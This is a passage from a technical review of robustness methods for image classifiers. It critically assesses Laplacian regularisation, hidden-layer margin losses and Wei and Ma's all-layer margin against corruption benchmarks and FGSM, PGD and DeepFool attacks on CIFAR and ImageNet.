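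Lassance and colleagues nevertheless report a significant improvement from the penalty alone, because they put these raw errors in an appendix and judge the networks by a different score. For each corruption and severity, they divide a network's error by its own error on clean images, then subtract the same ratio for the ordinary network:

score = E_corrupted / E_clean − E_corrupted(ordinary) / E_clean(ordinary).

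The ordinary network scores zero by definition, and lower scores are better. The average scores over the benchmark are −0.29 for the Laplacian network, −0.35 for the combination and +0.29 for the Parseval network.

A network can improve this score by making more mistakes on clean images. Using means to one decimal place, the ordinary network's error is 11.9% on clean images and 31.6% under corruption, a ratio of 2.66. The Laplacian network's errors are 13.2% and 31.3%, a ratio of 2.37. If its clean error had also been 11.9%, the ratio would have been 2.63 and the score about −0.03. Roughly nine-tenths of the reported improvement therefore comes from the Laplacian network's worse performance on clean images.

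The same problem appears in reverse with Parseval training, which made fewer mistakes than ordinary training on clean images and, on average, on corrupted ones, but has a worse score. The score can also change which network counts as more robust to an individual corruption. The Laplacian network made more mistakes than the ordinary one under defocus, motion and zoom blur, but is rated more robust to all three.

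Rosar Kos Lassance acknowledges in the thesis that this is not the benchmark's traditional measure, but considers it closer to the purpose of the work. The benchmark's basic measure divides a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error on the same corruption, then averages the ratios. A score of 100 means no change, and lower is better. The rounded errors in the table give about 96 for Parseval training, 95 for the combination and 101 for the Laplacian network, so the penalty alone brings no improvement by this measure.

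A second standard measure subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. *Representing Deep Neural Networks Latent Space Geometries with Graphs* (2020) reports 97.6 for the Laplacian penalty and 104.4 for Parseval training. *Structural Robustness* gives 92 and 103 respectively, because it averages the errors over all corruptions before taking the ratio. Subtraction also favours networks with a high clean error, though less than division does. Using the ordinary network's clean error would raise the Laplacian penalty's score of 92 to about 98.

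Relative scores help isolate the damage done by corruption, especially when comparing networks with similar clean accuracy. But raw errors are the right measure for anyone using a classifier on foggy or noisy pictures, because they show how many it gets wrong.

The average combines large improvements with large increases in error. The penalty cut the error under Gaussian noise from 48% to 39% and under frost from 32% to 26%, but raised it from 31% to 41% under changes in contrast. Lassance and colleagues describe impulse noise, fog and contrast as exceptions and argue that these corruptions move images too far. Impulse noise pushes some pixel values to their maximum or minimum, while fog and contrast rescale the whole image. The corrupted images may then lie outside the radius r within which the method is meant to provide robustness.

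The distances partly support this. The three exceptions have distances of 37, 51 and 57, and no other corruption exceeds 24. But being outside the radius would explain only why the penalty fails to help, not why it adds ten percentage points to the contrast error. Distance also predicts the other results poorly. Defocus blur moves images less than any corruption except JPEG compression, yet the penalty made it slightly more harmful. The penalty helped most against Gaussian noise, which moves images more than three times as far as defocus blur.

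The type of corruption may matter more than its severity. Laplacian regularisation helps most clearly against fine-grained corruptions such as Gaussian noise, shot noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, while blur and reduced contrast tend to do more damage with it than without it. Impulse noise is an exception, and results from one network on one dataset are not enough to establish the pattern.

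Other training methods produced much larger changes on the same benchmark. In *Structural Robustness*, a network trained on PGD examples had a mean error under corruption of 18.8% and a clean error of 12.8%. The network that appears to be its ordinary counterpart had errors of 24.4% and 5.0%, respectively. Lassance and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the PGD-trained network was larger and used data augmentation. Even so, a better ordinary training recipe may reduce error by much more than the drop from 31.6% to 31.3%.

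### Attacks on the undefended network

The Laplacian penalty looks better under FGSM, a one-step attack. With the perturbation scaled to a signal-to-noise ratio of 33, *Representing Deep Neural Networks Latent Space Geometries with Graphs* reports errors of 66.3% for ordinary training, 55.0% for Parseval training and 49.5% for the Laplacian penalty. In the journal's plots, the combination of Parseval training and the Laplacian penalty did best, whether the team added the perturbation before or after normalising the images.

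The method also did better against DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. Lassance and colleagues tested a tenth of the test images and report a median perturbation 50% larger than for the ordinary network and 12% larger than for Parseval training. This is the most direct evidence that the penalty enlarges the input margin, although DeepFool gives only an upper bound on that margin.

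The PGD results are far less favourable. With 20 steps of 0.002 and a limit of ε = 0.01, the median accuracies were:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.18% |
| Parseval | 1.72% |
| Laplacian | 5.2% |
| Both | 5.6% |

The journal version does not specify whether the limit of 0.01 applies to pixel values between 0 and 1 or to the normalised images, which have a standard deviation of 1. The attack can change each colour value by about two and a half of the 255 steps in an image file if the limit applies to pixel values, but by only about two-thirds of a step if it applies to normalised images. The team equates the limit with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 33. If that ratio is in decibels, it fits pixel values better, since typical CIFAR-10 pixel values would give about 35 and normalised images about 40.

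Either way, the limit is less than a third of the usual 8/255, and the attack still fooled the Laplacian network on about 95% of the images. Under FGSM at about the same signal-to-noise ratio, the network's accuracy was roughly 50%. Most of the images it still classified correctly under FGSM were therefore close to a decision boundary that the single step had missed.

The 2019 poster gives a different PGD result, with an error of 89.6% for the Laplacian network and 99.3% for the ordinary one, but does not give the attack settings. The Laplacian network's accuracy would be about 10%, twice the later figure. In both versions, the penalty helps a little but leaves the network very easy to fool. Lassance, Bontonou and colleagues (2021), in *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods*, describe the benefit more modestly, as robustness to random perturbations and "weak adversarial attacks".

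To check for gradient masking, the team generated FGSM examples on the best network of each type and tested them on the other three. The table gives each target network's accuracy.

| Target | Built on ordinary | Built on Parseval | Built on Laplacian | Built on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 60.74% | 61.49% | 72.51% |
| Parseval | 57.82% | – | 68.21% | 73.87% |
| Laplacian | 69.72% | 74.96% | – | 73.56% |
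| Both | 75.35% | 76.11% | 70.22% | – |

The Laplacian network kept 69.72% accuracy on adversarial examples built on the ordinary network, compared with 57.82% for the Parseval network and 75.35% for the two methods combined. Lassance and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the improvement. These results suggest that some of the benefit is real, but a transferred one-step attack is a weak test. Examples built on the combined network were also the least effective against the ordinary and Parseval networks, so its gradients may be less useful to an attacker.

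Lassance and colleagues respond to the poor PGD results by arguing that many applications are unlikely to face an adversary, let alone one with access to the network's parameters, and that they did not design the method only for attacks. This is reasonable, but it makes the corruption results more important, and those show little average benefit from the penalty alone.

### Adding the penalty to adversarial training

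The Laplacian penalty does not depend on a particular disturbance, so one can add it to adversarial training. The team first did this with FGSM examples and perturbations limited to 8/255. Adversarial training improved accuracy under Gaussian noise but lowered it on clean images, and its benefits did not carry over well to other attacks. In the published plots, adding the penalty gave the best median accuracy under noise, and networks with it were again the most robust to attack overall.

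PGD training is a harder test because it is already a much stronger defence. Lassance and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 in training and twenty in the attack, and limited the perturbation to 8/255 in both.

| Training | Clean images | Gaussian noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 76.39% | 71.25% | 32.78% |
| PGD and Laplacian | 76.36% | 72.26% | 33.72% |

The penalty raised accuracy under attack by 0.94 percentage points, or 94 of the 10,000 test images, and barely reduced clean accuracy. It helped much more when the network lost activations. The random choice of test images alone would give a single network's accuracy a standard error of about half a point, and the team reports no spread between training runs for the attack comparison. The gain under attack may be real, but it is too small to be convincing without that information.

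The baseline network was also weak. The PGD-trained network in *Structural Robustness* classified 87.2% of clean images correctly, about eleven points more than this one. It was larger and was trained with data augmentation, which could provide some of the same benefit as the penalty. It is not known whether the penalty would still add a point in such a network.

### CIFAR-100 and small ImageNet pictures

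The tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, address part of that concern. Lassance and colleagues used WideResNet28-10, a much wider network, with standard data augmentation, and averaged the results over three training runs. They set the signal-to-noise ratio to 15 for Gaussian noise and 33 for FGSM.

| Training | Clean images | Gaussian noise | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.7% | 12.6% | 20.5% |
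| Parseval | 80.1% | 14.8% | 22.0% |
| Laplacian | 79.4% | 15.9% | 23.0% |
| Both | 79.5% | 19.1% | 24.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the penalty improved accuracy on all three tests, including clean images. But the gain under FGSM was only 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 17 on CIFAR-10. The different dataset, network and augmentation could each have contributed, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The team did not report PGD results for CIFAR-100.

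On ImageNet32x32, a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the differences were smaller still. The Laplacian penalty raised clean accuracy from 52.1% to 52.4%, and accuracy under weak Gaussian noise, at a ratio of 33, from 36.8% to 37.4%. Combining it with Parseval training had worked best on most of the CIFAR tests with disturbed images, but it did worst here, with 43.8% on clean images and 29.9% under noise. Lassance and colleagues attribute this to their difficulty in tuning the Parseval penalty, which also lowered both figures when used alone. They did not test any attacks on this dataset.

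### Cost and replication

On CIFAR-10, training with the penalty takes 1.71 times as long as ordinary training, while PGD training takes 7.78 times as long. Parseval training takes 1.17 times as long and FGSM training 2.00 times.

Training with the Laplacian penalty alone takes less time than PGD training but protects much less against attacks. Networks trained with PGD still classified about a third of the images correctly at a perturbation limit of 8/255, while those trained with the Laplacian penalty alone classified about a twentieth correctly at a limit less than a third as large. The time saved is useful mainly to someone who wants resistance to certain kinds of noise and does not expect an attacker.

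Every comparison described here comes from the group that developed the method. No one else seems to have replicated the results, although a small replication could easily have gone unnoticed. The group has published its code, so other researchers could at least repeat the CIFAR-10 tests with data augmentation and a stronger attack.

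## A loss that demands a margin at chosen hidden layers

The Laplacian penalty is meant to keep the separation between classes steady, but it doesn't specify how large that separation should be. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues at Google Research proposed a loss that does. The user picks some layers, which may include the input and the output, and sets a target distance for each. Training then penalises any example whose representation at one of those layers is closer to the decision boundary than that layer's target.

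### Estimating the distance

The exact distance is too expensive to compute for a deep network, so the loss uses a linear estimate. Take an example x of class y and a rival class j, and let g(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x) be the difference between their scores. The two classes tie where g = 0. For a small step δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ,

so the step reaches the estimated boundary when ∇g(x)·δ = −g(x). Hölder's inequality limits how much a step of a given length can change the score difference:

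|∇g(x)·δ| ≤ ‖∇g(x)‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Some step always achieves equality, so the shortest step to the estimated boundary has length

d̃ = |f_y(x) − f_j(x)| / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖_q.

The value of p determines how the perturbation is measured. For p = 2, the measure is Euclidean length, and q = 2. For p = 1, it is the sum of absolute changes, and q = ∞. For p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single value, which FGSM and PGD limit, and q = 1. If the score difference is 3 and its gradient is (3, 4), the estimated distance is 3/5 = 0.6 in Euclidean length, 3/4 = 0.75 as a sum of absolute changes and 3/7 ≈ 0.43 as a largest change.

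For a linear classifier g(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere, so the estimate reduces to the exact distance |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. This is the margin of a support vector machine, an older method that finds the linear boundary with the widest gap around it. Rescaling w and b together does not move the boundary, so the method fixes their scale by requiring |w·x + b| ≥ 1 for every training example, with equality for the nearest ones. The smallest distance is then 1/‖w‖, so shrinking ‖w‖ widens the gap. The deep version has no such constraint to fix the scale of its hidden layers.

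### A hinge at each layer

Without the absolute value, the estimate is a signed distance r, positive for an example on the correct side of the boundary and negative for one on the wrong side. With a target margin γ, the penalty is max{0, γ − r}, called a hinge loss because it is flat once the example meets the target. If γ = 1, a correctly classified example at distance 0.6 adds 0.4 to the loss. A misclassified example at the same distance adds 1.6, since it has to reach the boundary and then go 1 beyond it.

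To demand a margin at a hidden layer, one replaces the input x by the representation h_ℓ and takes the gradient with respect to that. The loss for one example is then

Σ_ℓ Σ_{j≠y} max{0, γ_ℓ − (f_y − f_j) / ‖∇_{h_ℓ} f_y − ∇_{h_ℓ} f_j‖_q}.

The numerator is the same at every layer, and only the gradient norm differs. At the output layer that norm is constant, so the term is an ordinary output margin up to a fixed factor. Elsayed and colleagues summed the penalty over rival classes on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST they used only the class with the largest penalty.

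### Making the loss trainable

Each rival class requires its own gradient. Elsayed and colleagues used all nine rivals on datasets with ten classes, but only the highest-scoring wrong class on ImageNet, where they found that adding more increased computation without helping. They added a constant of 10⁻⁶ to the denominator and capped the loss, because a misclassified example with a tiny gradient can otherwise produce an enormous penalty. They also added ordinary cross-entropy, with a weight of 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet, which made training converge faster.

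The loss contains a gradient norm, so differentiating it in full requires second derivatives. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this with their most consequential shortcut, which is to recompute the norm at every step but treat it as a constant when updating the weights. On MNIST this made little difference to accuracy and saved a lot of memory. With all these measures, training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy alone.

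When the loss treats the gradient norm N_ℓ at layer ℓ as a constant, however, each active hinge pushes the weights in the direction that raises f_y − f_j, with strength 1/N_ℓ. This direction is the same for every layer, so adding a hidden layer to the loss changes only how much each example and rival class count in the update. The update also does not directly shrink the gradient norm, although a smaller norm would enlarge the estimated margin just as a larger score difference would.

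Cross-entropy also raises the differences f_y − f_j, each with a strength equal to p_j, the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class j. This push fades as the network becomes confident, while the margin loss keeps pushing until the estimated distance reaches its target, γ. On CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues set γ to at least 5,000 at every chosen layer, but the average estimated distance of test images at the input was about 100, compared with about 70 under cross-entropy. The target at the input was therefore almost never reached, so in practice the loss steadily pushed for larger margins instead of enforcing a specific one.

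### The results of 2018

The attacks were FGSM and IFGSM, an iterated version of FGSM much like PGD. The team tried all three distance measures. They trained some MNIST networks with a margin at the input only and others with a margin at every hidden layer and the output.

On MNIST, the margin networks matched the 99.4% clean accuracy of cross-entropy. At ε = 0.1, IFGSM examples generated using a cross-entropy network reduced an ordinary network to 67% accuracy, while the best margin network kept 90%. Networks with margins at all layers did better on every task than those with a margin at the input alone. Elsayed and colleagues see this as evidence for the value of hidden margins. If they used the constant-norm shortcut in these runs, the hidden terms only changed the weighting of examples and classes, so the advantage must come from that change.

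The CIFAR-10 network had 58 convolutional layers, with margins at the input, the output and three evenly spaced layers between them. Against IFGSM examples generated from a network trained with cross-entropy, a margin measured as a sum of changes improved accuracy by about 14 percentage points at ε = 0.1. In theory, a margin measured as the largest change should do best, because the attack limits the largest change, and on MNIST it did.

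Elsayed and colleagues also report 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 33, against the 69.1% published for Parseval networks without adversarial training. They took the Parseval figure from the earlier paper rather than retraining that method on their own network. When Lassance and colleagues trained a Parseval network themselves, it reached only 45% accuracy under FGSM at the same nominal ratio, 24 points below the published figure. A gap of 13 points between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

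On full-size ImageNet images, the margin and cross-entropy networks both had a clean accuracy of about 78%. Under white-box FGSM at ε = 0.1, the cross-entropy network had 33% accuracy and the margin network 44%. The margin network had 59% accuracy on adversarial examples made with a cross-entropy network. The white-box FGSM test was not a strong attack, because the undefended network still classified a third of the images correctly. By comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Lassance and colleagues had about 1% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD at a tenth of that ε.

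Gradient masking is a particular concern with this loss because the loss keeps raising score differences. Once the correct score leads by more than about 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero, so FGSM has no direction in which to perturb the input. Two results suggest that masking doesn't fully explain the improved robustness. The MNIST improvement was against a black-box attack, and on ImageNet the white-box attack did more damage than the transferred one, as expected if the gradients are informative. Neither result rules out partial masking, and the loss wasn't properly examined until later tests used stronger attacks.

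The other tests did not involve an attacker. On MNIST, margin networks also resisted Gaussian noise better than cross-entropy. With 80% of MNIST training labels randomly replaced by wrong ones, the network with a Euclidean margin still reached 96.4% on the test set, against 93.9% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean and largest-change versions were 4 to 10 points ahead across the range of label noise. Margins also helped when data were scarce, and the best version gained about 3.7 points with 68 MNIST training images. The label-noise and small-data results concern flaws in the training set, so they are not evidence that small changes to an image leave the prediction unchanged.

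### Rescaling a hidden layer

Rescaling can inflate a hidden margin, and so affect the loss, without changing the classifier. A network with a single input x, one hidden unit h = ReLU(2x) and a score difference g = 3h − 6 has its boundary at h = 2, which corresponds to x = 1. An example at x = 3 has h = 6 and g = 12, so its hidden margin is 4 and its input margin is 2.

Multiplying the first weight by 100 and dividing the second by 100 gives h = ReLU(200x) and g = 0.03h − 6. The example now has h = 600, and g is still 12. The hidden boundary moves to h = 200, so the hidden margin is 400, while the input margin is still 2. With a target of 100, the penalty at the hidden layer falls from 96 to 0 although the classifier has not changed.

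Gradient descent can lower the loss by rescaling if it uses the full derivative. The shortcut described above holds the gradient norm constant, so updates are directed only at raising g. Since rescaling doesn't change g, these updates don't favour it. Weight decay also discourages such a lopsided rescaling, which increases the sum of the squared weights in the example from 13 to about 40,000.

The scale still matters because it affects each layer's influence. Rescaling the example cuts the hidden gradient norm from 3 to 0.03, which makes that layer's influence 100 times stronger while the example falls short of the target. Elsayed and colleagues used the same target at every layer, so the scale a layer happened to have partly determined its influence.

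Batch normalisation, which standardises each feature over a batch, solves only part of this. As *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) explains, multiplying its input by a positive number does not change its output, apart from the effect of a small stabilising constant. Inflating the weights before it therefore does not enlarge the representation. But a learnable scale and shift usually follow, and multiplying both by c does enlarge it. If the next linear layer has its own batch normalisation, that normalisation removes the factor c, so the layer's weights need not even shrink to compensate. Measuring the margin before the learnable scale would avoid the problem.

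Another remedy is to normalise the margin itself. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses margins at several layers to predict how much worse a network does on test data than on training data, and finds it important to make them independent of scale. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), a thesis, describes the method, which divides the margin by the square root of the total variance of the layer's features. It also notes that Elsayed and colleagues did not normalise the margin.

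Dividing by the square root of the total variance cancels a common factor c, but ReLU units can also change scale individually. Suppose a layer has two units with variances 1 and 99, and the later layers do not use the second. The divisor is √100 = 10. Shrinking the unused unit to almost nothing reduces the divisor to about 1 and raises the normalised margin tenfold, again without changing any prediction. Normalising the margin also does not limit K, the stretching by earlier layers.

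Normalised hidden margins correlate with ordinary test accuracy. The thesis ranked 550 trained networks, in eight groups, by average margin and compared this with their ranking by test accuracy. The rank correlation averaged 0.51 for margins at the first hidden layer but only 0.24 for margins at the input. This is consistent with the gains in accuracy on unperturbed images that Elsayed and colleagues found with wrong labels and small training sets.

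### How far the linear estimate holds

The formula for d̃ assumes that the score difference keeps changing at its current rate all the way to the boundary. If the score difference is g(x) = x³ and the example is at x = 1, the boundary is 1 away, but the estimate is 1/3 because the curve is steep at the example and flattens out near the boundary. If g(x) = tanh(x) and the example is at x = 3, the estimate is about 101 when the true distance is 3, because the curve is nearly flat at the example. A loss built on the estimate can therefore reward a network for keeping the score difference flat around its training examples, even if the boundary doesn't move.

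Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measured the error in the linear estimate of distance to the boundary on a 12-layer network that told ships from planes. They described each CIFAR-10 image by 200 numbers instead of its pixels, which made it feasible to search for the nearest boundary point with general optimisation software. The linear estimate was too small by a factor of about two for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and the factor reached 20 or more for images further away.

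The direction of the estimate was more reliable than its length. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed the gradient until the prediction changed, the distance was on average only 1.06 times the shortest distance they had found. But for 7% of the images, that path left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary. The gradient also pointed further from the nearest boundary point as the distance grew.

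Their network used a smooth activation function, and the pattern seems less regular in ReLU networks. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* compares the linear estimate with a refined version of DeepFool. The two agree for images very close to the boundary but differ more as the margin grows. At the input, the linear estimate was too large on average for all ten networks in one group and nearly right for ten in another. At the first hidden layer, it was sometimes far too large and sometimes far too small.

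This matters more for the loss because the targets are so large. The estimate is most accurate close to the boundary, so a hinge with a small γ would act mainly where the estimate is reliable. Targets in the thousands keep the loss active on distant examples too, where the estimate may be wrong by a large factor.

Repeating the linear step, as DeepFool does, is more accurate. Guo and Zhang describe a method by Yan and colleagues that trains this way, and regard the loss of Elsayed and colleagues as a related method that is simpler and needs less computation. The computation increases steeply at hidden layers because their representations have so many dimensions. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) calls DeepFool computationally infeasible there. The later thesis did use it at the first hidden layer of its 550 networks, which took about ten days on one graphics processor,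 but it measured each network after training, whereas a loss needs the distance at every training step.

### A margin at the last hidden layer

At the last hidden layer, the rest of the network is linear, so the distance to the boundary needs no approximation. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2025), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, build a loss on this. They compute the centre m_c of each class in the space of last-layer features and require it to be at least δ_d from every boundary between its class and another. For the boundary with class i, the distance is

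|(w_c − w_i)·m_c + b_c − b_i| / ‖w_c − w_i‖,

where w and b are the weights and biases of the final layer. A second term penalises any example more than δ_v from the centre of its class. If training brings both terms to zero, the triangle inequality guarantees that each training example is at least δ_d − δ_v from the boundary.

The second term also counteracts rescaling. Nguyen and colleagues prove that rescaling can lower a margin term used on its own without changing any prediction. Shrinking everything can likewise lower a compactness term used on its own. But rescaling multiplies the margins and the spread of each class by the same factor, so it cannot widen the margins and tighten the classes at once.

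Neither term stops the earlier layers from amplifying small changes to an image. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the training images and pull the features of the noisy images towards the same class centres. They tested an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 after training with noise of standard deviation 0.06 (about 15/255). The table shows accuracy at several levels of test noise. Stability training, a comparison method, instead pulls the features of each noisy image towards those of its clean copy.

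| Training | Clean | Noise 8/255 | Noise 16/255 | Noise 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 92.73% | 87.73% | 64.93% | 50.32% |
| Clean and noisy images | 91.48% | 91.15% | 90.06% | 89.04% |
| Stability training | 91.13% | 91.26% | 89.12% | 84.62% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 92.67% | 92.61% | 91.15% | 89.42% |

Most of the improvement comes from the noisy images. At a noise level of 16/255, adding them to the training set raises accuracy by 25 points, and the new loss adds one more. The new loss helps more clearly on clean images, where it avoids most of the drop of about 1.3 points that noise training usually causes. The results on SVHN are similar, with the new loss reaching 90.9% at the highest noise level, against 90.4% for clean and noisy training alone.

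An ablation on clean CIFAR-10 images suggests that the margin term mattered less than the compactness term. The margin alone gave 92.25% accuracy, compactness alone 93.43% and the two together 94.01%.

The method also helped with disturbances that were absent from training. Nguyen and colleagues collected 1,897 photographs of dry, wet and icy roads and used the method to train a small network on them with Gaussian noise. When they covered random patches of the test pictures, the network classified 94.1% correctly, compared with 89.9% after ordinary training and 87.9% after training on clean and noisy images. The test set had only about 380 pictures, so the gain over ordinary training was about 16 pictures. The main experiments cover noise, covered patches and reduced resolution, and provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

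### A margin on the scores, with a consistency term

Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, moves the margin to the output and adds a separate term to limit sensitivity. The loss is cross-entropy plus

0.1 · max(0, 1 − (f_y − max_{j≠y} f_j))² + 0.5 · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̃)),

where x̃ is a slightly noisy and blurred copy of x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the predicted probabilities differ between the two. The reasoning is the d/K argument applied at the output: the first added term should raise the output margin and the second should keep the slope down. The extra pass through the network roughly doubles training time.

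With a 50-layer residual network, clean accuracy rose from 87.6% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 69.2% on CIFAR-100. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.9% to 43.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100. These starting accuracies are low. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary 18-layer network in Nguyen and colleagues' work reached 92.7% on clean images, and the one in Lassance and colleagues' work reached about 68% on corrupted images.

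Some of the gain on corrupted images may come from training on noise and blur, which are also in the benchmark. Khazem's breakdown by corruption type shows smaller improvements on corruptions unlike those used in training, with 0.8 points for weather effects and 1.3 for digital ones such as compression. AugMix, an established method that trains on mixtures of altered images, did better than the new loss in every category, and combining the two worked best, though training with AugMix takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

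The largest improvement was in calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between the two fell from 24.6 to 3.1 percentage points. However, much of this improvement can be achieved more simply. Dividing the ordinary network's scores by a single number, fitted after training, reduced its gap to 3.4 points, and the same correction reduced the new method's gap to 2.7.

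Khazem also checked whether the margin had grown only because the scores had grown. On CIFAR-100 the average output margin rose by 58%, from 2.31 to 3.64, while the length of the score vector rose by only 5%. The slope, estimated by adding random noise to test images, fell by 28%, so the ratio of margin to slope more than doubled. Khazem reports the same two margins for a residual network and for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a different architecture, so one pair is probably mislabelled. The slope estimate can also miss the steepest direction because it uses random noise. Khazem accordingly claims better calibration and resistance to corruption, but not certified protection against attack.

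## The all-layer margin: perturbing every layer at once

A hidden-layer margin measures how far one layer's representation can move before the network misclassifies an example, with no perturbation to the other layers. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, instead perturb every layer at once. Their all-layer margin is the size of the smallest combined perturbation that makes the network misclassify the example.

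Wei and Ma mainly wanted to explain generalisation, which is how well a network classifies unseen examples from the same distribution as its training set. Robustness concerns perturbed examples, and a network can have either property without the other. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" has an infinite input margin on every cat but misclassifies everything else. Another could label every test image correctly while its decision boundary lies very close to each one.

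### The definition and a small example

Start with h₀ = x and add a perturbation δᵢ after each layer:

hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + δᵢ‖hᵢ₋₁‖, for i = 1, …, k.

The last vector, h_k, holds the class scores. The all-layer margin is

m_F(x, y) = min √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_k‖²) such that h_k no longer favours class y.

The all-layer margin is zero if the network already misclassifies x. The factor ‖hᵢ₋₁‖ scales each perturbation by the size of the representation entering the layer.

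Suppose a network has one number per layer, with f₁(x) = x and f₂(h) = h − 0.81, and predicts class A when the output is positive. At x = 1 the output is 0.19. With perturbations δ₁ and δ₂, the output becomes (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) − 0.81. Changing the prediction by perturbing either layer alone takes a perturbation of −0.19. But perturbing both layers by −0.1 also brings the output to zero, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the combined size is only √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141. With k about equally sensitive layers, spreading the perturbation across them reduces its size by a factor of about √k.

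The image itself stays fixed in this definition, yet the all-layer margin still limits how easily a change to the image can fool the network. Such a change alters the first layer's output, and δ₁ alone can reproduce that alteration. If the first layer has Lipschitz constant K₁, it follows that

input margin ≥ m_F(x, y) · ‖x‖ / K₁.

In the example, this guarantees an input margin of at least 0.141, and the true margin is 0.19. An exact all-layer margin would therefore certify robustness without any separate limit on the later layers, but it is hard to compute. A gradient search, like DeepFool at the input, gives only an upper bound, and a certificate needs a lower bound.

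### The generalisation bound

Suppose a network fits all n training examples. With high probability over the choice of training set, Wei and Ma's bound is

test error ≲ (C₁ + … + C_k)/√n · √(average of 1/m_F²) · log² n + a small term.

The average is over the training examples, and ≲ omits a constant factor. Cᵢ is the complexity of layer i, which reflects how many functions it takes to approximate everything the layer could compute. For a weight matrix, Cᵢ grows with the size of the weights. So a network should generalise well if its layers are simple and its training examples have large all-layer margins.

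Because the bound averages over examples, a few examples with small margins have a limited effect on it. If 99% of the examples have a margin of 1 and the rest have a margin of 0.01, the square root is about 10. A bound based on the smallest margin would use 100.

Dividing by the complexities matters because rescaling the weights can still inflate the margin. For a linear classifier with inputs of length 1, the all-layer margin equals the output margin. Doubling the weights doubles both the margin and the complexity, so their ratio stays the same.

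Bounds based on the output margin worsen with depth because they depend on a count of how many different networks a set of layers can produce. To get this count, one replaces each layer with a nearby approximation and checks how much the output changes. The later layers can amplify a small error in the first layer by up to the product of their Lipschitz constants, so the first layer's approximation has to be finer by the same factor. This product grows exponentially with depth, which makes the count grow exponentially as well.

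The all-layer margin avoids this because the perturbations can absorb the approximation errors where they arise. Suppose layer fᵢ becomes f̂ᵢ. Adding

(fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) − f̂ᵢ(hᵢ₋₁)) / ‖hᵢ₋₁‖

to δᵢ restores exactly the same hᵢ, so no error passes to the next layer. For weight matrices, the length of this correction is at most the spectral norm of the difference between the two. The whole margin then changes by at most √(Σᵢ ‖fᵢ − f̂ᵢ‖²), and the complexities of the layers add up instead of multiplying. The proof needs perturbations at every layer for this reason; a margin at a single layer could not absorb errors elsewhere.

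The exponential factor can still return through the margin. If a network amplifies small changes at every layer, tiny perturbations will cause it to misclassify inputs, and 1/m_F will be very large. Wei and Ma remove the need to assume worst-case amplification for networks that don't amplify small changes this way on their training data.

The bound also gives only a loose estimate of the error. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, log² n/√n is about 0.52. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the bound falls below an error of 100% only if the typical margin exceeds about half the sum of the complexities. The bound is more useful as a guide to which quantities matter. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) uses it this way to derive bounds for another training method, CSST. Deriving these bounds extends the theory but does not test it.

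### Jacobians and hidden-layer norms

To get something computable, Wei and Ma estimate the margin from quantities measured at each training example. A perturbation δᵢ moves the output of layer i by ‖hᵢ₋₁‖ · ‖δᵢ‖. The remaining layers stretch that movement by at most Jᵢ, to first order, where Jᵢ is the spectral norm of the Jacobian of the scores with respect to layer i's output. The network errs once the total effect uses up the output margin γ. Up to a constant factor, the margin is therefore at least about

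γ / √(Σᵢ (‖hᵢ₋₁‖ Jᵢ)²).

In the two-layer example, both norms and both derivatives are 1, and the formula gives 0.19/√2 ≈ 0.134, close to the exact 0.141. Large hidden representations reduce the all-layer margin because each perturbation is proportional to them, and large Jacobians reduce it further because the later layers amplify the perturbation. A large output margin helps only if it is large relative to these two quantities.

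Earlier bounds by Wei and Ma, and by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter, used similar quantities but took the worst value of each over the whole training set, so the worst Jacobian might come from one image and the smallest output margin from another. The new bound evaluates all three quantities on the same image and then averages over the training set.

A rigorous version of the estimate needs extra terms for how quickly the Jacobians change, so the activation function must be smooth. The derivative of ReLU jumps, so for ReLU networks Wei and Ma state the bound only in terms of the all-layer margin, which they consider hard to compute exactly. The wide residual networks in their experiments use ReLU, so the computable version of the bound does not apply to them.

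### The adversarial version

For robust classification, Wei and Ma take the smallest all-layer margin among all permitted versions of an image:

m_adv(x, y) = min m_F(x′, y) over every permitted x′.

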